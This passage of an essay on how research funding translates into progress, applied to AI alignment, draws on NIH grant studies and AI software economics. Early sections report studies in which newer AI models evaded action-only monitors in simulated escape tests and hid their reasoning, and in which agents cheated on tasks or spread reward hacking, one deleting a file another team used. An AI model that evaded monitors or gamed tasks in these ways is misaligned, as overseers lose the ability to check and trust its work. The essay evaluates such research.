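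A broader reply is that useful safety work often can't be separated from capability. An AI system has to understand what people want before it can reliably do it. Likewise, a method for checking work that humans can't judge would help a supervisor catch subtle sabotage, but it would also give developers a better training signal for difficult tasks. A funder who refused to support anything with a spillover would have to reject both kinds of work. But the safetywashing study found that capability didn't raise scores in several areas, including resistance to jailbreaks and some measures of bias. Some spillovers are therefore justified, but they should still be measured.

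Whether a spillover matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a method cuts the risk from an advanced system by 10 percent but brings that system forward by two months. The method does harm overall if two more months of preparation would have cut the risk by more than 10 percent. If a rival lab would have found the same method a week later, most of the harm and most of the benefit disappear. Labs also have a commercial reason to pay for safety work that improves their products, so a donor who funds such work may only be replacing money that a lab would have spent anyway.

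### Adoption and expert judgment

Alignment progress could be measured by which methods labs adopt in their products, and training models on human feedback would then be one of the field's great successes. Adoption shows that a method works at full scale and that a lab thinks it is worth the cost. But labs may adopt a method because it sells, and they don't always disclose what they use. A method intended for much more powerful systems might also go unused for years and still be valuable.

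It is better to measure what the adopted methods achieve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long its testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a fortyfold increase. This is progress in deployed systems, but every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The extra time might stop a casual user but barely slow down a determined group.

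Experts can consider unpublished work and judge whether a result matters for alignment. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with experts in labs, government, nonprofits and universities to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. Expert judgments are hard to put into a production function because they have no natural unit, although some models use quality-adjusted research years. Experts may also overrate their own specialities, and they disagree about which ideal of alignment counts.

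*Loss of Oversight* warned in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. AISI has since been able to compare that assessment with test results. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The May assessment correctly predicted the decline but underestimated how fast some of it would happen.

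### A moving target

Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how improvements in models weaken this monitoring. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did.

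Research can make progress while the measured result gets worse. Suppose monitors catch 90 percent of harmful actions by this year's models and 80 percent of those by next year's, but would have caught only 60 percent of next year's without the research done in between. The research then added 20 percentage points, even though the score fell by 10. A plot of spending against the score would make the money look harmful. But nobody observes the 60 percent, so a lab could excuse almost any decline by saying it would otherwise have been worse.

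Longer tasks also raise the standard an agent must meet. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a 10-step task and a 63 percent chance in a 1,000-step task. Developers would have to cut the failure rate per step by a factor of about 100 to keep the risk per task the same.

### Why cheating rates don't reveal the return on spending

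Current models differ enough to suggest that some developers have made much more progress than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the range. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

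These scores don't show that OpenAI gets a better return on its alignment budget than Google. Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model, cheated in only 8.0 percent of runs, so most of the gap between the highest and lowest scores also exists within one company. The labs don't publish their alignment spending for each model, and the models differ in many other ways, including their training data and the tasks developers rewarded them on. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, but Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

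Rankings also depend on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A company could have spent heavily on that problem and little on cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated in a UK AISI test on cybersecurity tasks.

Even the wording of a task can change the result as much as a new generation of models might. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. The strictest warnings cost almost nothing and reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 33 percent of agents cheated when they had no earlier work from teammates to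 look at, compared with 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A lab could learn more about its return on spending by running the same tests on one model before and after applying a method with a known cost.

### Were the big research programmes worth it?

Interpretability is the largest area in the conference count, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, and one of the hardest to assess. The most prominent study of safety benchmarks, by Ren and colleagues, left out interpretability, which it calls transparency, because the area had no well-established benchmarks.

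Researchers disagree about what interpretability research has achieved. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. A much simpler method was better at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and the team cut back its work on the tool. The next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. The two positions are partly compatible, because one tool can fail while the wider programme remains promising, but they imply different priorities for additional funding.

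The dispute over the cost of interpretability research is partly about what its researchers would have done otherwise. The opportunity cost was high if they would have worked on tests and safeguards that labs could use at once, but may have been low if they would have joined capability teams, even if the research produced few practical results. The value of interpretability can also change after the money is spent. If models' written reasoning stopped being a reliable guide to what they are doing, a way to look inside them would be worth much more.

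Ren and colleagues consider much research on supervising superhuman AI to be repackaged capability work, and call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research. One commenter on Finke's analysis thought the world would be slightly safer if the labs had no safety teams, arguing that nothing those teams do could prevent human extinction. Better benchmark scores or a longer list of papers would not persuade someone with that view. DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders was more useful, because it compared an expensive method with a cheap one on a task that somebody needed done.

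## When science gets more money, how much more science results?

Biomedical research has had several of the natural experiments that alignment research lacks, largely because of how the world's largest research funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), awards its grants. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each NIH institute, usually responsible for one group of diseases, then funds them in order of priority until its budget runs out. Economists can therefore compare applications that fell just above and just below this cutoff, known as the payline.

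According to the best-known estimates, winning an NIH grant does little for a scientist's output, but extra NIH money for a research area leads companies to patent a good deal more. Both results can be right, despite seeming to contradict each other, because rejected scientists often find money elsewhere, while a bigger budget for a whole field also helps people who never received a grant.

### The effect on the person who gets the grant

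In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. A grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent.

NIH staff pass over some well-scored applications and fund others with worse scores, so the comparison has to allow for their choices. Economists do this by dividing the gap in publications at the payline by the gap in the chance of funding. If applicants just above the line are 50 percentage points more likely to win a grant and publish half a paper more on average, the estimated effect of a grant is one extra paper. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of an NIH training programme for young researchers, warns that comparisons at a cutoff don't fit many funding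 systems. In that programme, though, reviewers' scores predicted who would become an independent scientist better than the staff's choices did, so the staff may have added more noise than information.

Small effects are common in other countries too. Benavente and colleagues (2012) found that grants from Chile's national research fund increased the number of papers but not their quality. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect of Russian grants on young medical researchers' articles or citations. The largest effect known to its author was in physics, where grant winners published six more papers than rejected applicants.

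If one more paper is a 7 percent increase, the NIH applicants would have published about 14 papers in five years without the grant, so their labs evidently have other money. Jacob and Lefgren give this as an important reason why their estimate is too low.

Suppose Ana and Ben have nearly equal scores and the NIH funds Ana. Ben takes his proposal to a medical charity, which funds it instead of Carla's. Ana and Ben each publish three papers, so a comparison at the payline shows no effect. But without the NIH grant, the charity could have paid for only one of the three projects. The grant added a project, and the comparison missed it because Carla, the unfunded researcher, was far from the payline.

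The comparison can also overstate the effect of funding. If Ana uses her grant to hire a researcher who would otherwise have worked for Ben, her output rises and his falls. The gap between them grows by twice the number of papers the researcher writes, although the field has gained nothing.

### The effect on a whole field

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured what happens to a research area when its budget grows. The researchers sorted NIH grants from 1980 to 2005 into 14,085 areas, each a combination of a disease, a scientific topic and a year, such as cancer research on cell signalling in 1990. They counted the patents drug and biotechnology companies obtained in each area.

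To avoid reverse causation, Azoulay and colleagues looked for research areas that got more funding by chance. Each committee ranks the applications on its own topic, and an institute merges the rankings from many committees into one list. An application's place in that list depends partly on which other applications its committee happened to review that year.

They took the 25 applications on either side of each payline and assumed that, by chance alone, half of an area's applications in this window would succeed. If an area has 10 applications in the window and 7 succeed instead of 5, it receives a windfall of about $3.2 million, based on the average grant size of $1.6 million. The windfalls looked random, since they did not predict an area's past or future windfalls or its funding from applications far above the payline.

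In the preferred estimate, an extra $10 million produced 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 5.3 (standard error 1.37). The elasticity of patents to funding is 0.44, with an interval from about zero to 0.9. Ordinary regression with the same controls gave 3.6 patents with a smaller standard error of 0.8, but it is more vulnerable to bias from reverse causation. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues had estimated 2.3 patents, well within the margin of error.

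The average area had $41 million of funding and about 25 related patents, or 6 per $10 million. The next $10 million added fewer than half as many. Many of those 25 patents would have existed without the NIH, so the true average return is lower than 6, and the drop is not clear evidence of diminishing returns.

Azoulay and colleagues also tried to value the patents. One of their estimates is $23.4 million of drug sales for each $10 million of NIH money, and others range from about $14 million to $30 million. Sales are not profits, so this doesn't prove that the spending paid for itself. The estimates also leave out the benefit to patients beyond what they or their insurers pay, and the value of research that never led to a patent.

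The results took a long time to appear. Within ten years, only about 20 percent of the grants awarded from 1980 to 1985 had produced research cited in a patent. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5 percent had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

### Crowding out

Crowding out happens when new funding replaces money or effort that someone would have supplied anyway. A drug company might drop a project because the NIH has started paying a university to do the same thing. The NIH's results would then look impressive even though total research had barely changed.

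Azoulay and colleagues tested for crowding out by counting all company patents in an area, including those that did not cite NIH research. If companies had abandoned one project for every project the NIH started, the total would have stayed the same. Instead it rose by 2.7 patents per $10 million, slightly more than the 2.3 patents that cited NIH papers. That is good evidence against complete crowding out, but it can't rule out partial crowding out, because both numbers have standard errors of more than one patent. Companies may also have spent less and still patented more, for example because they hired NIH-trained scientists.

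Research also spills over into other fields. Over half of the patents from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly-Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies and found that tracing citations would miss about half of the spillovers. If a discovery helps Ana and Ben equally, comparing them won't show the benefit.

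Which estimate is more useful therefore depends on who is asking. Jacob and Lefgren's suits a scientist who wants to know how much a grant will help her own output, and Azoulay and colleagues' suits a government setting a research budget. A donor is somewhere in between, and has to work out who would have paid otherwise. Asking rejected applicants where they got their money is a good start, but the donor also needs to know what the replacement funder gave up, as the charity gave up Carla's project when it paid for Ben's.

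### How much goes into higher pay?

Money can also crowd out research by making researchers more expensive. Goolsbee's study of scientists' wages, described earlier, found that pay rose most in occupations tied to defence spending, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Companies without a government contract had to match the higher pay and could afford fewer scientists, so the government's research partly displaced theirs.

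The size of the effect depends on ε (epsilon), the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage increase in the number of scientists when pay rises by one percent. A one percent rise in pay brings in ε percent more scientists, so the total salary bill rises by about 1 + ε percent. The elasticity of staff with respect to the salary budget is therefore:

ε / (1 + ε)

If ε is 0.5, doubling the budget buys 26 percent more scientists and raises their pay by 59 percent. If ε is 2, it buys 59 percent more scientists and raises their pay by 26 percent. The formula assumes that the funder pays for the whole occupation. A funder who employs only a small fraction of the occupation can usually hire at the going rate.

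The supply of researchers also responds more slowly in some fields than in others. Training a physicist takes many years, so ε may be low in the first year of a spending increase and much higher ten years later. Higher pay persuades students to enter the field, so it isn't all wasted. But a donor who needs results within three years can't count on students who haven't started their doctorates.

The patent estimate already includes any effect on pay within the research areas that received windfalls, because it measures patents per dollar of funding. But a windfall for one small area hardly affects what biomedical scientists earn in general. If the NIH increased every area's budget at once, the areas would all compete for the same people, and each would probably produce fewer patents per dollar. Natural experiments on a small part of a field therefore tend to overstate the returns to a large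 expansion.

### Sudden growth and a sudden stop

Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and then the growth stopped. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2009) concluded that the rapid rise and later slowdown caused substantial adjustment problems and did not fix the poor career prospects of young scientists. They recommended that funders favour younger researchers, who have more years left to use what they learn.

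When an agency's budget stops growing, its money for new grants can fall sharply. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year, its grants last four years, and it pays for them one year at a time. If its budget has been steady, $75 million goes to existing grants and $25 million to new ones. Now the budget doubles over five years, as the NIH's did, and stays at $200 million. In the fifth year the agency has $66 million for new grants. In the sixth it has $42 million, 36 percent less, because it is still paying for the larger grants it made during the boom.

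If the agency doubled its budget in a single year, the swing would be far worse, with $125 million for new grants that year and $25 million in each of the next three.

The boom also trains and attracts more people, who apply for their own grants a few years later. Real agencies can soften the swing by planning ahead, but the NIH has limited room to do this. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* shows that the number of new competitive grants has closely followed the inflation-adjusted budget. According to Statecraft's *What’s Wrong with NIH Grants?*, an interview with a former head of the agency's external funding, the NIH once funded 60 percent of applications and now funds 10 percent. The doubling explains only part of that long decline, but it shows how far the number of applicants can outgrow the money.

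Even a short gap in funding does damage. Tham (2020) studied labs whose NIH money stopped temporarily because of a delay in renewing a grant. Over the two years around the delay, the labs cut spending by more than 20 percent in an average month and by more than 90 percent at the worst point. Most of the reduction was in payments to employees, and labs with other grants cut less. A lab that lets people go may have to train their replacements when the money returns, so its research can fall by more than its spending.

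Some of those people may leave for good. In a survey of 1,000 NIH-supported researchers, 13 percent said their labs had lost people to other countries because of changes in NIH funding (Ostertag, 2026, *13 Percent of NIH Researchers Reported That Their Labs Lost Researchers*). The survey does not give the number who left, and some labs may have replaced them.

### Paying scientists to change topic

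A funder who wants more work on a neglected problem can train newcomers or pay established scientists to switch. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the NIH's targeted calls, which set money aside for research on chosen topics, to estimate how much a funder must pay scientists to switch. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications and then looked at who applied.

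Scientists strongly preferred to stay close to their past work. The NIH had to offer about four times as much expected funding to make up for a call that was one standard deviation less similar to that work. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so the NIH could also attract scientists by making grants easier to win.

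One standard deviation is not a big change. In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A closely related next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine, also in monkeys, while an average one would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. It takes the fourfold increase to move the virologist from the dengue project to the HIV-related one.

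Small differences in how similar scientists' work is to a funding call matter most among those who fit it best. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether scientists applied as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less than similarity.

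Biomedical scientists have good reasons not to switch topics. A single piece of lab equipment can cost more than $100,000, and years of expertise may be of little use on a new topic. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. If scientists had been avoiding those topics for other reasons, the high price of getting them to switch may partly reflect how unappealing the topics were.

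Targeted funding could still be worthwhile. Myers found that the scientists who applied to targeted calls tended to be more productive, and that this might more than offset the cost of attracting them. The fourfold figure therefore doesn't mean that redirected research costs four times as much per result.

### Who gets the money, and on what terms

The same budget may also produce more if funders change the conditions attached to it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The charity gave its scientists a lot of freedom and tolerated early failure, while the NIH reviewed its grantees more often and expected specific results. The charity's scientists produced high-impact papers at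 a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new directions.

This is weaker evidence than a comparison at a payline. The charity picked people it expected to do exceptional work, and may have noticed promise that their earlier publications didn't show. Its support also brought prestige and a lot of money, so we can't attribute the whole difference to patience.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) avoided the selection problem by offering academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, presumably because researchers without a permanent job still need something to show when the grant ends. Longer and larger grants also made academics less concerned with speed, which suggests that some scientists race each other mainly to win the next grant. These are survey answers,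 though, and people may behave differently with a real grant.

Choosing different scientists could matter even more. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding. Scientists who expect to achieve more with an extra dollar should be willing to give up more for it. The median professor would pay 10 cents for each dollar of funding, and $68 for one hour less of administrative work.

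Bertolotti and colleagues used these answers, along with each person's salary, working hours and existing funding, to estimate how productive the professors believed themselves to be. Within a major field, someone at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as someone at the 10th. In narrower fields, and with controls for other differences, the ratio was 29. Moving existing money and time to the scientists who could use them best would raise total output by about 160 percent. Without reallocation, the same increase would take about 40 percent more funding.

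Those last two numbers imply that a 40 percent larger budget would raise output by 160 percent, an elasticity far above one. Bertolotti and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers changing their behaviour when they have more resources, and partly to the mix of researchers whose output goes up. Plugging that elasticity into the idea equation would be a mistake. Bertolotti and colleagues also call their estimates plausible upper bounds, because they rest on hypothetical choices and on what scientists expect to achieve. Professors who overrate themselves would look more productive than they are.

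If funders could already identify the best scientists, cutting the lowest-rated grants would do little harm. *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study in which Clancy, Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat examined such a cut. They identified the lowest-scored 40 percent of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 and looked for links to drugs approved in this century. More than half of the drugs had some link to research from those grants.

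This doesn't mean that half of new drugs wouldn't exist if the NIH had been smaller. A patent may cite a paper that its inventors didn't need. And if each cited NIH paper had an independent 40 percent chance of coming from a grant that a smaller NIH would have cut, a drug that drew on five NIH papers would have a 92 percent chance of being linked to at least one such grant. Still, the result suggests that research with mediocre scores is often useful. The 2019 patent study also found that, among funded grants near the payline, better-ranked ones did not produce noticeably more papers or patents.

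### Which estimates carry over to alignment?

| Study | What changed | Estimated effect | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and Lefgren | One NIH grant of about $1.7 million | One more paper in five years, or 7% | Too low if rejected applicants found other money |
| Azoulay and colleagues | $10 million more for a research area | 2.7 more company patents; elasticity 0.44 | 95% interval from about 0 to 5.3 patents |
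| Goolsbee | More government research spending | Higher pay; usual estimates of the benefit 30–50% too high | Depends on how fast the supply of scientists grows |
| Myers | A call one standard deviation further from past work | Takes about four times the expected funding | Based on biomedical scientists and possibly unpopular topics |
| Tham | A delay in renewing a grant | Spending down over 20% in an average month | Smaller for labs with other grants |
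| Bertolotti and colleagues | Same resources, different scientists | 160% more output | Plausible upper bound, from a survey |

An estimate is useful for alignment if the reason behind it applies there too. Jacob and Lefgren's figure of one extra paper doesn't meet this test. Their applicants ran established labs and had several possible funders, whereas one funder supplies much of the philanthropic money for alignment. But a rejected alignment researcher may get a job offer from a frontier lab. If the job is in alignment, the grant would have changed the researcher's employer more than the amount of alignment research. If it is in capability research, the grant would have kept the researcher working on alignment. A count of papers after five years could be the same in both cases.

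The elasticity of 0.44 is the most relevant number in the table, because it covers a whole research area and allows for crowding out. It is a reasonable first guess for how modest budget increases affect useful output. But its interval includes nearly everything from no effect to almost proportional growth. It also comes from a mature science with a large drug industry ready to turn papers into products. Alignment has far fewer potential users, at the frontier labs, and nobody has shown that they respond to outside research in the same way.

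The lucky NIH areas also received only a little more money than expected in a year, while Coefficient Giving's announced commitments are nearly tripling in a year. Azoulay and colleagues note that their estimate captures only the effect of unanticipated funding, so it leaves out scientists who enter a field because they expect it to grow. Coefficient Giving's growth may attract many such people, but it may also bid up pay and leave too few good projects to fund. These effects work in opposite directions, and we can't determine from the NIH data which is larger.

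Goolsbee's mechanism also applies to alignment research, though the size of the effect may differ. The government dominated the market for some kinds of defence scientist, so its spending pushed up their pay. Alignment funders are small buyers in the market for machine learning researchers, where companies largely set pay. More grants will hardly change machine learning salaries in general, but they could raise the pay of the few hundred people who already have alignment experience.

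Switching topics is probably easier in alignment than in biology. A machine learning researcher can start on alignment with much the same software and hardware, without building a new lab. Myers's estimate also concerns people with a publication record to protect, while a young field can grow by recruiting students who have not yet chosen a topic. But moving a pure mathematician into alignment, as Coefficient Giving's new institute is meant to do, is a much bigger change than moving a biologist from dengue to HIV.

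The survey by Myers and Tham gives funders reason to be cautious about copying the Howard Hughes charity's grants. Few researchers at alignment nonprofits have tenure, so a five-year grant may not lead them to take bigger risks unless a secure job follows it. Large differences between researchers seem likely in alignment too, but picking the best ones is harder when most have short track records and people disagree about what counts as progress.

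The lesson of the NIH doubling applies most directly to alignment. Alignment funders often commit several years' money at once, which protects grantees from a sudden gap mid-project. But if a donor makes a billion dollars of two- and three-year grants in one year, most of those grants will come up for renewal at about the same time. Organisations that have doubled their staff will then need similar sums just to stay the same size. The labs in Tham's study fared better when they had other grants, but many alignment nonprofits have few other funders.

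## Do returns fall as a field grows?

We can't infer from the NIH patent study what would happen if a whole field grew tenfold. Better evidence comes from industries that kept improving for decades while employing more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with progress across industries, products and firms, and found that in all three, the same amount of research produced less progress over time.

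### Research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the yearly growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and 20 years later the same growth takes 400 researchers, research productivity has fallen by 75 percent.

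The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The pace held for decades, but keeping it up eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore halved about once a decade over roughly 40 years.

Critics usually dispute the conclusions people draw from these numbers more than the numbers themselves. The blog Nintil points out that Bloom and colleagues calculate how much research a year of progress takes, not whether progress has slowed. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes the related argument that growth can continue as long as research effort rises fast enough to make up for falling productivity. Research effort rose by about 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015. Technical AI safety could also make up for falling productivity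 this way for a while. At 21 percent a year, its staff would take about 15 years to grow 18-fold.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of unit. The paper measures progress in percentages because its formal purpose was to test a prediction of certain growth models, according to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. But 20 doublings make a chip about a million times denser. Measured in transistors added to a chip each year, output per researcher rose more than 50,000-fold over the same 40 years.

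In alignment, the choice of unit can also change the result in the opposite direction. Suppose ten person-years of work cut an AI agent's failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and ten more cut it to 0.01 percent. Returns are constant in percentage terms, since each ten person-years removed 90 percent of the remaining failures. But the first ten prevented 9,000 failures per million uses, and the second ten prevented only 900. Anyone who says that returns to alignment research are falling should therefore specify whether they mean the percentage of failures removed or the number prevented.

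### Easy problems and duplicated work

Research productivity can fall because researchers solve the easy problems first, or because people working in parallel duplicate one another's effort. The idea equation keeps the two apart. It implies that research productivity, the growth rate of knowledge per researcher, is:

θ × R^(λ − 1) × A^(−β)

The R term captures duplication, and the A term captures the loss of easy problems as knowledge accumulates. If λ is 0.5, an 18-fold increase in chip researchers cuts productivity by a factor of √18, or 4.2, through duplication, and harder problems explain the remaining factor of 4.2. If λ is 1, there is no duplication and harder problems explain the whole decline. The Moore's law figures are consistent with both values of λ.

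The two causes would look different if a field suddenly shrank. If half the researchers left, those who remained would get in each other's way less and become more productive at once, but the easy problems would still be gone.

Duplication may also get worse as a field grows. Early researchers can take the tasks that are easy to do separately, leaving newcomers with work that is harder to divide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests this about a fast-growing population of AI researchers, but it could apply to people as well. In one version, the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Doubling from 100 to 200 researchers then raises the pace by 15 percent, while doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by only 10 percent.

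Some duplication is worth funding. If two groups independently test the same alignment method, much of the second group's work counts as waste in the idea equation. But if a second team tries to break a safeguard and fails, developers have more reason to trust that safeguard.

### Do large fields get stuck?

Large fields may also have trouble noticing new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish many papers each year, citations go disproportionately to already famous papers. New papers rarely become highly cited, and the ones that do don't gather attention gradually. New papers also become less likely to disrupt existing work.

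A likely reason is that a researcher can skim the abstracts of 200 papers a year but not 20,000. In a field that publishes 20,000, most people rely on the papers everyone else cites, and an author has to relate new work to those papers to find readers.

This is weaker evidence of falling returns than the chip data, because citations measure attention rather than progress. The same papers might stay famous because they are right. Chu and Evans also acknowledge in their supplement that the passage of time, rather than field size, could explain the pattern. A young field may try many approaches until it finds a fruitful one, which then attracts more researchers. In that case, the field's growth would be a result of its canon settling rather than the cause.

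Alignment research is small by these standards, but its papers compete for readers with the rest of machine learning, which is enormous. That competition could cause a new approach to alignment to be overlooked long before alignment itself is crowded.

### Returns to AI software research

Research on AI software is the technical field closest to alignment research, and it uses many of the same skills and tools. Software here means everything in an AI system except the hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data. Unlike alignment, AI software has a usable unit of progress. Efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute.

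Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, measures returns to research effort with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.7 times as much, and if r is 3, it takes only 1.26 times as much. In the idea equation, r is the ratio λ/β.

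Eth and Davidson care whether r is above 1 because they want to know what happens if AI systems take over all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency would then let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, that more than makes up for the problems getting harder, and progress speeds up. Nothing special happens at 1 in a field of human researchers, where each doubling is harder than the last even if r is 3.

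The naive method described earlier gives a rough estimate of r. Efficiency in image recognition doubled about every 9 months from 2012 to 2022, so if research effort doubled every 12.6 months, r would be 12.6/9, or 1.4. A more careful analysis by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of people publishing on computer vision and deep learning, also produced a median estimate of 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

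| Field | Central estimate of r | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.2 times |
| Algorithms in general (very rough) | 4 | 1.2 times |

Moore's law is the most famous example of falling research productivity, but it also shows very high returns. Chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over 4 times, which gives an r of nearly 5, higher than anything in the table.

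Forethought then raises the AI estimates to a best guess of 1 to 4. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting, might double r, and so might new abilities that efficiency figures miss. But the compute used to train the largest AI systems grew about fourfold a year while researchers were making these discoveries. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore come from having the compute to run more and larger experiments. With hardware fixed, the estimate falls to about 0.5 to 2. This lower range is more relevant to a funder who adds alignment researchers without adding compute.

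### How good are the software estimates?

The data on both research inputs and outputs are poor. Counting authors or papers ignores changes in how much each researcher contributes. On the output side, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that frequent measurements of software progress are rare.

It isn't clear what produced the measured gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of them might come from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that work better at larger scale. If a lab discovers one such change and then trains ever larger models with it, measured efficiency keeps rising for years without any new ideas. Dividing that growth by the number of researchers would overstate what the later researchers achieved.

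Newer estimates are similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, from work by Ho and Whitfill. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which covers reinforcement learning and language models among other areas, stresses that the full range includes values above and below 1. Its measure of research effort for language models starts from the number of published papers on language processing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks AI companies to publish their own efficiency gains and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, which would help more than another analysis of the same public records.

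Separate estimates of λ are weaker still. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an r of 1.25 from earlier research by Erdil and colleagues. It sets λ to 0.4 and divides by 1.25 to get 0.32 for β (which it writes as φ). Another of its calculations uses a λ of 0.14. Doubling the number of researchers at a given moment raises the flow of new ideas by 32 percent if λ is 0.4, but by only 10 percent if it is 0.14. A funder can't work out which to expect from an estimate of r, because λ and β can both change while their ratio stays the same.

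So nobody should use an r of 1.4 in a model of alignment as a whole, but a lab could estimate r for a narrow alignment problem. For example, it could measure how many hours of human checking it takes to catch 90 percent of planted sabotage, and how many times that number halves each time research effort doubles. The lab would have to hold compute constant or account for it separately, and the result would apply only to that problem.

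### Why returns might be logarithmic

The definition of r implies that each doubling of total effort adds the same number of software doublings. Cotton-Barratt's argument, mentioned earlier, leads to a similar pattern without using any data on past progress.

Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty D. Researchers solve it when their total effort reaches D, and get nothing before then. We don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of this kind of ignorance, Cotton-Barratt proposes that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing D. On a logarithmic scale, where 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, our beliefs about D then form a wide, smooth curve. A flat line between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y, is a crude but workable approximation. The chance of solving the problem with total effort z is the fraction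 of that line we have covered:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z adds ln 2 / ln(y/x), however large z already is. With x at 10 person-years and y at 10,000, each doubling adds 10 percentage points, as in the example at the start.

For a funder, the more useful number is the chance that the next person-year solves the problem, given that earlier work has failed:

1 / (z × ln(y/z))

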